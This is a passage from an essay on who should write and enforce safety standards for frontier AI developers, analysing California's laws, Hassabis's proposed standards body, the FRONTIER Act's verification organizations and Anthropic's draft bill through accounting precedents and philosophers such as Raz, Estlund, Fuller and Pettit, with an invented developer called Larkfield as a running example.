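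Developers can help decide what a test should measure, but someone else has to write the questions. If Larkfield knows the exact questions in a test, it can train its model to answer them, whether or not the model has become any safer.

### California: seats for engineers, decisions for officials

California considered giving each group its own seat. In the version of SB 813 that the Assembly's privacy committee examined in July 2026, a seven-member commission would have written the standards. One member would have come from a business that develops or uses AI and has more than 100 workers, and another from a business with fewer than 100. The other five seats would have been for an academic, civil society, workers, the accountancy profession and the Attorney General.

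By Pitkin's tests, this commission would have represented small developers rather weakly. The governor would have chosen the small-business member, so no small business would have authorised that person or been able to remove them. The seat could also have gone to someone from a company that uses AI but doesn't develop it. The California Chamber of Commerce had a different complaint, that no seven people could know enough to set standards for every industry.

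Legislators removed the commission on 24 August, a change that the Business Software Alliance welcomed while still opposing the bill. Under the law that the governor signed, a state body, the Government Operations Agency, makes the decisions. It must report to the legislature on the findings of its working groups, which are made up of safety experts and rival companies' engineers. Consumer groups, trade unions and start-ups are on a longer list of parties that the agency consults "as appropriate", according to the text on GovBuddy. AI companies and safety experts are therefore guaranteed a place, while workers and civil society lost the seats that the earlier version would have given them.

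The agency could correct this by inviting them anyway, since the law sets only a minimum. It would probably also have to pay them, because a tenants' association, unlike Larkfield, can't spare someone for six months of meetings, and SB 813 provides no money for participants.

From 2029, the companion law, AB 1405, will allow only registered auditors to audit the controls that AI companies need to comply with state law. The auditors' fees fund the register. Auditors may not check their own work or assign anyone who, in the past year, had a major role in the company's work under audit. Individuals can report an auditor's misconduct to the agency, which gives the public a way to hold auditors to account, but not the people who write the standards.

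AB 1405 also requires registered auditors to follow "widely recognized industry standards" where suitable ones exist, according to the text on CalMatters. If the biggest companies wrote those standards, smaller developers will face them in every such audit, even if the agency carefully balanced its own working groups.

### Hassabis's standards body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a national standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He based the idea on FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency. The new body would set the thresholds for a "frontier-class" model and test such models for dangers like helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to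 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

| | California's two laws | Hassabis's proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who is seated | Engineers from competing AI companies and safety experts, plus anyone else the agency invites | A board with an independent majority, plus industry, government and open-source members |
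| Who pays | Companies pay for their audits, and auditors pay for the register | Mostly the AI industry |
| Who decides | A state agency sets the criteria for IVOs | The new body sets thresholds and tests, under federal oversight |
| Who must take part | No company has to hire an IVO | Nobody at first, later every developer of a frontier model for the US market |

The idea of an independent majority comes from an interview in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), in which Hassabis imagined winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, on the board. The essay says only that independent experts and open-source representatives will be among the members. Neither explains who would appoint them, which matters because an expert picked by the leading developers would be independent of them in name only.

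Nobody on the board would speak specifically for workers, consumers or people living near a plant that runs a frontier model. The government's members might speak for them, since they answer to elected politicians. But Hassabis wants the rules to cover models from every country, and developers and the public abroad cannot vote for those politicians.

Industry funding is also a risk, though Hassabis has a fair reason for it, since large-scale testing needs expensive computers and people whom AI companies would otherwise hire. It would be safer for the law to fix each company's contribution, because a developer that could cut its payment after a bad result would have some power over the next one.

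Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that start-ups and open-source developers would find a complex certification process much harder than OpenAI, Google or Anthropic would. Hassabis's proposal eases this problem by exempting any model below the frontier, so Osier would have nothing to do until it built a frontier model. It would then face tests that its biggest competitors had helped to design, because Hassabis wants the body to develop the first tests in consultation with the frontier developers. But he says the body should later write its own tests and keep them secret from the companies.

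FINRA offers a better model here than Hassabis's outline. Its small member firms elect some of its governors and can vote them out. The SEC must also approve most changes to FINRA's rules. In 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm until the SEC had a chance to review the decision. An AI body that could keep a model off the market would probably need the same kind of check. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the SEC would oversee the new body as well, although the agency's experience is with stockbrokers.

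Hassabis also suggests updating the tests perhaps every quarter. If Osier crossed the threshold in 2030 and found that a test didn't suit its model, it could ask for a change in the next update, provided somebody on the board had a reason to listen.

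## Expertise and delegation: standards written by neither developers nor legislators

A standards body like the one Hassabis proposes would write rules for Larkfield, although neither Larkfield nor voters chose its members. They could claim to know more about dangerous models than legislators do, and to be less biased than Larkfield. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known argument that advantages like these can give someone a right to be obeyed.

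### Raz: authority as a service

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz argues for a service conception of authority, in which an authority's job is to help people do what they already have reason to do. A directive binds someone if she would act on her own reasons better by following it than by working out for herself what they require. The directive then replaces her own weighing of those reasons. Suppose a guide tells a hiker to keep left of a ridge on a glacier. The hiker already has reason to avoid crevasses, and the guide knows where they are. If she overrules him whenever the right-hand path looks firmer to her, she loses most of the benefit of having a guide.

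Applied to Larkfield, the argument runs:

1. Larkfield already has strong reason not to cause a catastrophe.
2. Larkfield would act on this and its other reasons better by following an expert body's testing rules than by relying on its own judgement.
3. A body whose directives help someone in this way has authority over them on that subject.
4. So the expert body has authority over Larkfield on testing.

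This argument does not depend on Larkfield's agreement. If it works, premise 1 of the authorship objection (that others may hold a party only to standards it wrote or accepted) is false.

Few would dispute that Larkfield has reason not to cause a catastrophe, but it has less obvious reason to defer to outsiders, since its engineers may understand their model better than anyone else. Raz accepts that expertise can make authority vary from person to person. For example, he says an expert pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority on drug safety, even if most people are. Larkfield could say that it is in the same position.

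But Raz also has advantages other than knowledge in mind. An authority may be less biased, or better placed to coordinate people. Larkfield's engineers may know their model best and still judge it too leniently when a rival is launching next week. And a rule that binds every developer would let Larkfield run the costly tests that it skips only because its rivals do, even if whoever wrote the rule knew less about the models than any of the developers.

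Like Buchanan and Keohane, Raz thinks a directive can bind even when it is mistaken. He suggests there may be an exception for clear mistakes, which people can spot without reconsidering the whole question. A clear mistake need not be large. Someone who adds up a long column of whole numbers and gets a fraction knows the total is wrong without redoing the sum, even though it may be off by very little. Similarly, if a report describes the wrong model, Larkfield could reject it without repeating the tests.

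### Estlund: being right and being in charge

The political philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what should be done, but he denies that this puts them in charge. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he replies to the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know which diet would add five years to your life, but that doesn't entitle her to fine you for ignoring it.

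Raz can answer this example with a condition he added in later work, that an authority is legitimate only on matters where deciding correctly is more important than deciding for oneself. People should generally choose their own desserts, but it is more important that hospital patients survive a cyberattack than that Larkfield's managers decide about testing for themselves.

This answer doesn't settle who the experts are. Estlund holds that a justification for ruling people must be acceptable to every qualified (roughly, reasonable) point of view. Reasonable people who agree that experts should decide can disagree about which experts. Some AI researchers expect a catastrophe unless developers slow down, while others think such fears distract from harms AI already causes. Each group would nominate a different board, and Larkfield could reasonably object to a board drawn entirely from either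 group.

Estlund does think that people can come under an authority without agreeing to it. He imagines a flight attendant who orders a passenger to help the injured after a plane crash, and a passenger who refuses to accept her authority. Estlund argues that because the refusal is wrong, it has no effect, and the passenger has to obey as if he had agreed, which Estlund calls normative consent. By the same reasoning, if it would be wrong for Larkfield to refuse every outside check on a model that might kill thousands of people, refusing doesn't free it from being checked. But the crash had one obvious person to take charge, while Larkfield, as with Hobbes's arbitrator, may do nothing wrong by turning down any particular organisation that offers to check its model.

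A legislature can give an expert body the authority that expertise alone doesn't provide. On Estlund's account, an elected legislature gets its own authority from democratic procedures, not from its members' superior knowledge. Those procedures do better than chance at reaching sound decisions, and they don't require anyone to accept that some other group of citizens is wiser. If Congress names a testing body, the body's expertise is a good reason to choose it, but its right to give orders comes from the statute.

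Authorisation means little, though, if the legislature decides nothing itself. A law that told a board to "make AI safe" would leave the board to choose how much safety, at what cost and for whom. American courts require Congress to give at least an "intelligible principle" to whoever receives its power, but they interpret that requirement loosely. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court accepted an instruction to set air-quality standards at the level "requisite to protect the public health". When a private body is involved, courts also check that a public official stays in charge. The Court held in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) that a private company could help calculate what telephone companies owe to a subsidy fund, because a federal agency made the final decisions. In the case of James Carter's coal company, by contrast, its own competitors had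 made the rules.

### Who writes what in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would do more than any other bill to put private experts in charge of judging developers. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it with Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists four more sponsors, two from each party, and shows that the House referred the bill to two committees that day. It was still before Congress in late October, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). If it passes, it will displace much of the state legislation on frontier AI. The sponsors' summary, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, lists the Illinois audit law among those the bill is meant to displace.

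The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) classifies developers of frontier models by their revenue and spending on AI development over the previous 36 months. A "large" developer had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion. A "very large" one had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. Osier, the invented start-up with $10 million a year in revenue, would be in neither group. Larkfield, with $5 billion a year, would be very large if it had also spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

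Every large developer would have to hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it had followed its own published framework, much as in Illinois. A very large developer would also have to retain a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) to assess whether its framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate. A developer whose framework allowed almost anything could therefore pass the annual audit and still fail the IVO's assessment. The IVO would report at least every six months and cover models the company uses only internally.

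"Adequate" has a legal definition in the bill. The developer's safeguards must ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. Congress would write that test, but other people would write most of what an IVO needs in order to apply it:

| Part of the standard | Who writes it |
| --- | --- |
| The test that benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | Congress |
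| Minimum requirements for developers' frameworks and for IVOs' assessments | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Benchmarks, metrics and methods for judging whether a developer passes | Each IVO, with the Under Secretary's approval |
| The developer's own risk thresholds and safeguards | The developer |

The Under Secretary, a new official appointed by the Secretary of Commerce, would make these rules through notice and comment within 180 days. An organisation applying for a licence must submit a plan setting out its proposed methods and how it will keep them up to date. Before granting the licence, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate. Expert panels can advise on these decisions.

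Penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation apply to conduct such as refusing an IVO access or failing to respond to its report. A poor assessment carries no automatic fine, though the Under Secretary must make rules on when corrective action is mandatory. If an IVO concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary can suspend the model, subject to the developer's rights of reply and appeal.

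Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said in September that the company supports parts of the bill, including the independent assessments. That is narrower support than headlines suggested. CBS News described it as the first time OpenAI had backed a federal requirement of this kind. The support is hard to read as acceptance of the whole standard, since the IVOs' metrics don't exist yet.

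### Twenty billion dollars against a trillion

Suppose an IVO expects Larkfield's new model to produce $20 billion of benefits, and thinks the worst plausible accident would do $1 trillion of harm. If the probability of the accident is 0.1%, the expected harm is $1 billion, and the model passes easily. At 3%, the expected harm is $30 billion, and the model fails. The dividing line is a probability of 2% ($20 billion ÷ $1 trillion).

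Two competent assessors could place the same model on opposite sides of that line without disagreeing about any fact. Suppose each asks the same ten specialists for a probability, and nine answer 0.1% while one answers 29%. The median, or middle answer, is 0.1%, so an assessor who uses the median passes the model. The average is (9 × 0.1% + 29%) ÷ 10, or about 3%, so an assessor who uses the average fails it. Both methods are defensible, but the average makes the result depend on one specialist, and the median would be the same however high that specialist's answer was.

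The $1 trillion involves choices too. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $13.2 million in 2023. If all the harm consists of deaths, $1 trillion represents about 76,000 of them at that price. An assessor who valued each life at half as much would put the harm at $500 billion:

| Method | Probability | Size of harm | Expected harm | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
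| Median of the specialists | 0.1% | $1 trillion | $1 billion | Pass |
| Average of the specialists | 3% | $1 trillion | $30 billion | Fail |
| Average, with half the value per life | 3% | $500 billion | $15 billion | Pass |

Whoever chooses the estimation method therefore decides much of the result, and the bill leaves that choice to each IVO unless the Under Secretary makes it. If the Under Secretary doesn't choose a method, Larkfield could hire a licensed IVO that uses the median. This problem is part of the question of who should choose the assessor.

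Even if everyone agreed on the numbers, the test would ignore how cheaply the harm could be prevented. A model with $20 billion of benefits and $19 billion of expected harm passes, even if a $1 million safeguard would cut the expected harm to $1 billion. American negligence law handles this better. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Judge Learned Hand compared the cost of a precaution with the harm it could be expected to prevent. By his reasoning, a company that declined to spend $1 million to prevent $18 billion of expected harm would plainly be at fault. The Under Secretary could close this gap by requiring cheap and effective safeguards in every framework, but the definition itself does not require them.

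The test also adds up gains and losses regardless of who gets them. Savings for companies that use the model to write software can outweigh deaths among people who have never used it. A legislature may decide that such a trade is acceptable, as it does when it permits motorways. But that is a decision about values, and knowing a lot about AI doesn't qualify anyone to make it.

### Anthropic's draft: evaluators without a licence

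In October 2026 Politico published a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would also require independent evaluators to examine developers' models, but it has no equivalent of the FRONTIER Act's licensing. Hashim (2026) writes in an opinion piece, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and could certify themselves. The department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

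Under this draft, the assessor who uses the median and the one who uses the average could both go into business without any official having to find their methods adequate. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". His prediction is plausible, because the developer pays the evaluator and nobody could disqualify an evaluator for using a lenient method. A self-certified evaluator also hasn't shown the expertise that Raz's argument requires.

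Anthropic's approach has some merit, because a licence gives the government power over who may judge a developer. The FRONTIER Act would place that power in the Commerce Department, which had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. An Under Secretary could use it to shut out assessors whose findings embarrassed the government. Anthropic's draft would instead make the department persuade a federal court before blocking a model, and the court would decide without deferring to the department or the evaluators. Hashim attributes the draft to a company that a "capricious executive branch" had targeted. But the court requirement would protect developers from arbitrary officials even if evaluators needed a licence. Congress could keep the licences and let courts review any refusal to grant one.

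Hashim considers the draft's provisions better than the FRONTIER Act's on developers' security, models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, as saying that federal policymakers had wanted to see the company's proposals as a bill, and that the text didn't include everything the company wants to become law. After the criticism, Cimino said that Anthropic would rewrite the wording on state laws, which was "not precise enough".

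### Accounting rules and the companies that follow them

Listed companies in the United States have long had to be audited against rules they didn't write. In 1934 Congress gave the SEC power over their accounting, and the SEC left most of the rule-writing to committees of practising accountants. Critics thought these part-timers were too close to their clients. In 1973 an independent body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), took over. Its seven members worked full time and had to cut ties with their former employers. That December the SEC recognised the board's standards as authoritative.

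A company can comment on the FASB's draft standards but cannot vote on or veto them, and its auditor checks its accounts against the finished rules. Companies tolerate this arrangement, but that shows only perceived legitimacy. Still, anyone who accepts premise 1 of the authorship objection must condemn the audits of nearly every listed company in the country, unless entering the stock market counts as accepting its rules.

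The FASB's independence proved limited when it tried to change how companies accounted for stock options. An option gives an employee the right to buy shares later at today's price. Suppose a company made a profit of $100 million before counting the $30 million of options it gave its staff. Under the rules of the time, it could usually report the full $100 million. In 1993 the FASB proposed counting the options as an expense, which would have reduced the reported profit to $70 million.

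Companies fought the proposal hard, especially in Silicon Valley. They argued that it would hurt young firms and that nobody could value such options reliably. In May 1994 the Senate voted 88 to 9 for a resolution urging the board to drop the plan, and Senator Joseph Lieberman proposed making the SEC vote on every new standard. The board backed down, and its 1995 rule encouraged companies to count options as an expense but let them put the cost in a footnote instead. The board made the expense compulsory only in 2004, after a series of accounting scandals. The House had voted 312 to 111 that July to block most of the change, but the Senate never took up the bill.

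The 1994 Senate vote pressured the experts to reach the conclusion that influential companies wanted. It didn't change the law, and the experts remained officially responsible for the conclusion. Some would call the vote democratic, since elected senators were correcting an unelected board, but a legislature that disagrees with an expert body can overrule it by statute, so that voters can see who made the decision. AI developers have at least as much influence in Washington as the technology companies of 1994 had, so an AI standards body should expect similar pressure.

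The scandals also exposed weaknesses in auditing. The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding large debts. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other work for it. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a private body supervised by the SEC, to inspect and discipline audit firms, which had regulated themselves. The FASB continued to set accounting standards, but compulsory fees on listed companies replaced the voluntary contributions that had partly funded it, so companies could no longer withhold money over a standard they disliked.

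In 2010 the Supreme Court ruled that the SEC's commissioners must be free to remove members of the oversight board at will. The decision was about the president's constitutional powers, but it also made a private regulator more directly accountable to voters.

Accounting is an imperfect precedent for AI assessment. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) mostly decides how companies report what they have done, so a company that lost $3 billion can pass its audit by reporting the loss correctly. An independent verification organization (IVO) would have the much larger power to judge whether a developer's risks are acceptable.

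Accounting also separates the people who write the rules from the people who apply them. One board writes the standards that every audit firm uses. Under the FRONTIER Act, each IVO would propose its own metrics and then apply them, so the accounting precedent supports having a single body write the metrics more strongly than it supports the bill's arrangement.

Above all, accountants have much better measurements. Merchants have kept double-entry accounts for more than five hundred years, and auditors can count cash and ask a bank to confirm a balance. Even the option values that companies called unmeasurable can be estimated fairly well. They depend heavily on how much the share price is likely to move, and doubling that estimate might as much as double an option's value. Share prices also provide new evidence every day. In the Larkfield example, by contrast, the two estimates of risk differ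 by a factor of thirty, and experience would correct them very slowly. If every model had a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe, there would still be about a 40% chance (0.97³⁰) that thirty models in a row would cause none. It would take about a hundred models without a catastrophe before anyone could say with much confidence that 3% was too high.

### Hadfield's regulatory markets

Slow measurement is also the main difficulty for the theory closest to the FRONTIER Act's design. Gillian Hadfield, a law and economics scholar, set it out in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019) with Jack Clark, who then worked at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic. They propose that governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Companies would have to buy regulation from a licensed regulator of their choice. The government would check the results and withdraw the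 licence of any regulator that fell short.

The argument for private regulators is that AI changes faster than legislators can write detailed rules, and that governments struggle to hire people who could earn far more at a developer. Private regulators could pay competitive salaries and invest in better tests, and competition would reward the one that found the cheapest way to reach the required level of safety. But competition could equally reward the most lenient regulator, so the system depends on the government noticing when a regulator falls short.

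For self-driving cars, the government could set an acceptable accident rate and count the accidents. Private regulators could then compete on how to reach it, and a lenient regulator would soon have a bad record. For catastrophic risks from AI, the government can't wait for a bad record. The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to fail the test, unless the IVO had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. But unless a catastrophe occurred, the Under Secretary would have to discover the failure by making another estimate, which could be as uncertain as the IVO's.

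Another objection to delegation is that it hands value choices to private bodies. Hadfield answers that elected governments choose the outcomes, so private regulators choose only the means. This works well when the outcome is as specific as an accident rate. "Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk" is much less specific. To apply it, an IVO would have to assign a value to a death and decide whose benefits count, so an unelected company would be making those choices for millions of people.

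The FRONTIER Act would place some controls on these companies. Congress's auditors would report every year on how independent the IVOs are, and each developer would have to publish its assessment reports, with redactions. But the bill would protect licensed IVOs, even careless ones, from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, unless someone could prove that the IVO's wilful misconduct had caused a death or serious injury. This protection may be necessary to persuade anyone to take on the work, since one claim could ruin a small firm, but it would also make the Under Secretary's supervision nearly the only check on bad judgement.

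The Under Secretary could remedy this by setting the value of a life and the rule for combining experts' estimates, after public comment, and leaving the measuring to the IVOs. Developers and the public could then argue about those choices before anyone applied them. The bill already gives the Under Secretary the power to do this.

It would help a great deal, although measuring can't be entirely free of values. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that how much evidence a scientist should demand before accepting a claim depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. A factory can accept weaker evidence that its belt buckles are sound than that its medicine isn't poisonous. Likewise, an IVO that calls Larkfield's safeguards secure after two hundred failed attempts to defeat them has judged how much a mistake would matter. It should have to publish the planned number of attempts before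 the tests begin, so that the Under Secretary can require more, such as two thousand.

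## Fair treatment of a developer that did not write the standard

A developer can accept that officials had the right to set a standard and still complain about its treatment under that standard. Officials might keep the standard secret, change it halfway through the audit, or send an assessor who has already decided the result. If the assessor publishes its methods before it starts, Larkfield has time to prepare, even if Larkfield lost every argument about what those methods should be.

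### Fuller: rules that people can follow

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller illustrates such failings with the story of King Rex, who tries to reform his country's law and fails in eight ways. Rex first decides each dispute without any general rules. Later he writes a code but keeps it secret, judges people by rules he makes after the event, and issues laws that are unintelligible or contradict each other. He also makes it a crime to sneeze in his presence, which people cannot always avoid. He then changes the code so often that nobody can keep up, and once he has a decent text, he ignores it in his judgments.

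Fuller thought rules exist to let people guide their own conduct, and each of Rex's failures prevents that. Rules therefore have to be general, public, prospective (applying only to later conduct), clear, consistent, possible to obey, reasonably stable and applied as announced. Fuller saw this as a kind of bargain in which citizens obey the rules and the government, in return, judges them by those rules and no others. Larkfield is likewise entitled to be judged only by the announced standard, whoever wrote it.

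H. L. A. Hart objected that poisoners have principles of good practice too, and following them doesn't make poisoning moral. A standard that told developers to switch off every safeguard could meet all eight requirements, so meeting them doesn't make a standard good. The list can still be used to tell when a penalty would be unfair, because nobody deserves punishment for breaking a rule they had no way to follow.

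Some items on this list would give developers stronger grounds for complaint than others. The classified threshold in the American voluntary framework is hard to defend as a public rule. Secret test questions are easier to defend, because a school can publish its syllabus and pass mark without publishing the exam. Larkfield needs to know what a test covers, how the auditor scores it and what counts as a pass.

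Two assessors can make conflicting demands of the same company. Suppose Larkfield's own framework promises one test, and its independent verification organization (IVO) recommends a different one. If Larkfield switches tests without amending its framework, the auditor who checks it against that framework will report a deviation. Larkfield can meet both demands if it has time to amend the framework first.

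Larkfield can obey a limit by not releasing its model, even if developers call the limit impossible because no existing model meets it. But if Larkfield had to hire a qualified auditor and there weren't any, it could escape that duty only by giving up much of its business. The FRONTIER Act partly avoids this problem, because the largest developers would not need an IVO until a year after officials first license one that has room for a client. However, the annual audit against a developer's own framework would start a year after the bill became law, whether or not competent auditors existed by then.

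### When the measuring method changes halfway

The requirement that rules be prospective is harder to apply, because AI testers keep finding better methods. Suppose a public standard says that no more than 2% of attempts to defeat Larkfield's safeguards may succeed. In January the auditor makes 200 attempts, and 3 (1.5%) succeed. In August researchers publish a new kind of attack. The auditor uses it for the final test in November, and 30 of 200 attempts (15%) succeed. The auditor also repeats the January attacks, and again 3 succeed.

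The repeated test shows that Larkfield's safeguards haven't got worse since January. The auditor has found a weakness that was there all along. A fair report would say both that Larkfield met the standard by the method in use when the audit began and that its safeguards are now inadequate. Fining Larkfield for the whole year would be retroactive, but telling it to fix the weakness by Christmas would not.

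The US Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012). It set aside findings of indecency against two broadcasters because the regulator had changed its policy on brief swearing and nudity after the programmes aired, so the broadcasters had no fair notice. The ruling did not depend on the merits of the new policy.

A new method can also change the standard without anyone admitting it. Whoever chose the 2% limit had the old attacks in mind, and the same limit is much stricter when the attacks are stronger. Perhaps it should be that strict, but the authority that set the limit ought to say so, because otherwise the auditor alone has changed the standard.

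Freezing the method until the audit ends would be worse, because the auditor would have to ignore a weakness that criminals already know about. The FRONTIER Act rightly pushes assessors to keep their methods and findings current. An IVO would have seven days to report new information that overturned an earlier favourable finding, and would lose its licence if technology made its methods obsolete.

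The bill gives developers less help with the transition. It expressly guarantees prospective treatment only for changes to the size and computing thresholds that decide which companies the law covers. Those changes take effect at least 180 days after publication and apply only to later obligations. But officials may only raise the thresholds, which releases companies from duties, so developers hardly need this guarantee. A similar rule for penalties based on new test methods would be more useful.

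### Generally accepted practice in a new field

Illinois requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards. In American accounting, this phrase refers to a specific set of rules that the profession began adopting in the 1940s. AI auditors have no comparable set of rules.

The Korea Times' *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026), a column reprinted from the Chicago Tribune, argues that the Illinois law describes a profession that does not exist. The law requires competence, including experience with experts in AI safety, but there is no licence, register or disciplinary board. Accounting firms know how to check a company against a stated framework but lack a method that covers advanced AI. Specialist laboratories know the technology, but they test models and don't usually certify compliance. The column's two authors founded an AI assurance company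 and would gain from a new profession, though their description of the gap seems fair. They go too far in suggesting that the law rules out laboratories with research ties to developers. By their own account, it forbids shared financial interests, which an unpaid research relationship may not create.

Fuller thought a rule could be clear without being detailed. Lawmakers can use phrases such as "due care" when those phrases already have a meaning in ordinary life or in a trade. This doesn't yet justify using "generally accepted" in AI audits, because there is too little practice for the phrase to refer to.

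The duty to follow accepted practice falls on the auditor, but the developer may face the consequences if the auditor fails to do so. The FRONTIER Act has similar wording and penalties of up to $1 million a day. Suppose Larkfield hires a reputable firm, and officials later decide that the firm's methods were not generally accepted. It would be reasonable to make Larkfield repeat the audit, but unfair to fine it unless it had picked the firm because the methods were lax.

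Developers create some of the vagueness themselves. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* points out that companies publish commitments such as "we may also solicit external expert input", which nobody can meaningfully audit.

Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, warn that current approaches to auditing AI can be "actively harmful" as well as insufficient. They want a standing board for audit standards. Such a board could publish a list of accepted methods before each audit year, so that Larkfield and its auditor both knew what the phrase meant. The list would need regular revision, and auditors should be free to go beyond it to look for new dangers. But a developer that passed the listed tests could then expect no penalty for failing an unlisted one.

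### Pettit: being able to answer back

Fair rules do little for Larkfield if nobody can make an auditor follow them. The philosopher Philip Pettit makes this problem central to his account of political freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* (2003) describes people whose welfare depends on other people's decisions and who have no recourse. Pettit thinks they lack freedom even if the decisions turn out well, just as a slave with a kind master is still unfree.

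Pettit (2004), in *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain*, starts from the familiar idea that democracy lets a people assert its collective will, mainly through elections. He adds a second dimension, contestation, in which people can challenge what the government does in their name. In related work he compares voters to authors and challengers to editors, who didn't write the text but can send it back.

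This comparison suggests an answer to the authorship objection (that nobody may hold a developer to a standard it neither wrote nor accepted). Perhaps Larkfield doesn't need to be an author of the standard if it can act as an editor by contesting decisions. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit says that effective contestation requires, roughly, that decisions rest on reasons people can dispute, that people have a channel for objecting, and that somebody can hear the objection impartially and act on it. An auditor that announced "fail" without explanation would not meet the first condition.

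Larkfield's neighbours can make the same demand. A company that decides alone how much danger they live with has unchecked power over them, and so does an auditor that passes the company without giving reasons. If letting people challenge power makes it acceptable, the neighbours need a way to challenge the auditor's decision as much as Larkfield does, including when that decision is a pass.

### The right of reply in the FRONTIER Act

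Section 5 of the bill, as the U.S. House of Representatives has it, sets a timetable for responding to an IVO's assessment. There is a faster one for the supplemental reports that an IVO sends when an earlier finding no longer holds:

| Step | Regular assessment | Supplemental report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer tells the IVO how it will carry out the recommendations | Within 14 days of receiving the report | Within 7 days |
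| IVO gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough | Within 7 days of the reply | Within 7 days of the reply |
| Developer sends officials its response and the IVO's opinion | Within 30 days of receiving the report | Within 21 days |

This is more a right to discuss the remedy than to dispute the finding. Suppose the IVO tested an old version of Larkfield's model by mistake. Larkfield couldn't correct the error before the Under Secretary of Commerce saw it, because the IVO must send the report to both at the same time. Larkfield could point out the mistake in its reply, but the IVO only has to say whether the planned remedies are adequate, and the bill provides no appeal against the finding.

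Sending the report to both at once stops a developer from pressuring the IVO to soften a draft. A short period for correcting factual errors would preserve that protection if officials could see what had changed. The Under Secretary can order a new assessment to "reproduce or validate" a finding, but Larkfield has no right to demand one. If the Attorney General sued for a penalty, Larkfield could defend itself in court, but by then its customers would have read the report, because the company must publish a copy within 30 days of receiving it.

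The published copy may leave out trade secrets, personal information and anything that would endanger security or public safety, but only as far as reasonably necessary. It must describe what kind of material is missing and why. If an attorney general thinks Larkfield has redacted too much, the Under Secretary has 30 days to review the redactions and may read the full report in private. Officials can get the unredacted assessment on request. This seems a sensible compromise, because someone outside the company can check whether the secrecy is justified.

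The bill gives the public much less say than it gives developers. People can report a safety incident confidentially, but the Under Secretary can choose whether to review their reports, and must review every incident report from a developer. If a model that runs a chemical plant passes its assessment, for example, the bill gives the plant's neighbours no formal way to challenge the result.

### Stopping a model first and arguing later

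The stakes are higher under section 8, which allows the Secretary of Commerce to suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary can begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary view of the danger. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to respond or fix the problem before the order. The Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too urgent, but must explain why in writing.

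Larkfield would then have 10 days to apply for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from the application to hold it and decide. The Secretary must hand over all the information behind the order and bears the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill doesn't define this phrase, but in federal contracting rules it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is a fairly low standard of proof.

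A provisional order lapses after 45 days, or 7 days after the hearing decision if that comes sooner. To keep the model suspended, the Secretary has to make a full written finding and issue a final order. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding.

Except on constitutional claims, Larkfield can't go to court until there is a final order. The burden then effectively moves to Larkfield. The judge may set the order aside only if it is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. The order stays in force in the meantime unless the judge decides otherwise.

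Suspending a model before holding a hearing is reasonable when the model might help someone release a virus next week. But Larkfield could lose 45 days of sales before a judge looked at the evidence, or about $600 million if all of its $5 billion annual revenue came from that model. The Secretary also chooses the officer who runs the hearing, so the department would in effect be judging its own case. A judge could review the evidence within days of a provisional order while the model stayed suspended, which would protect Larkfield without adding to the danger.

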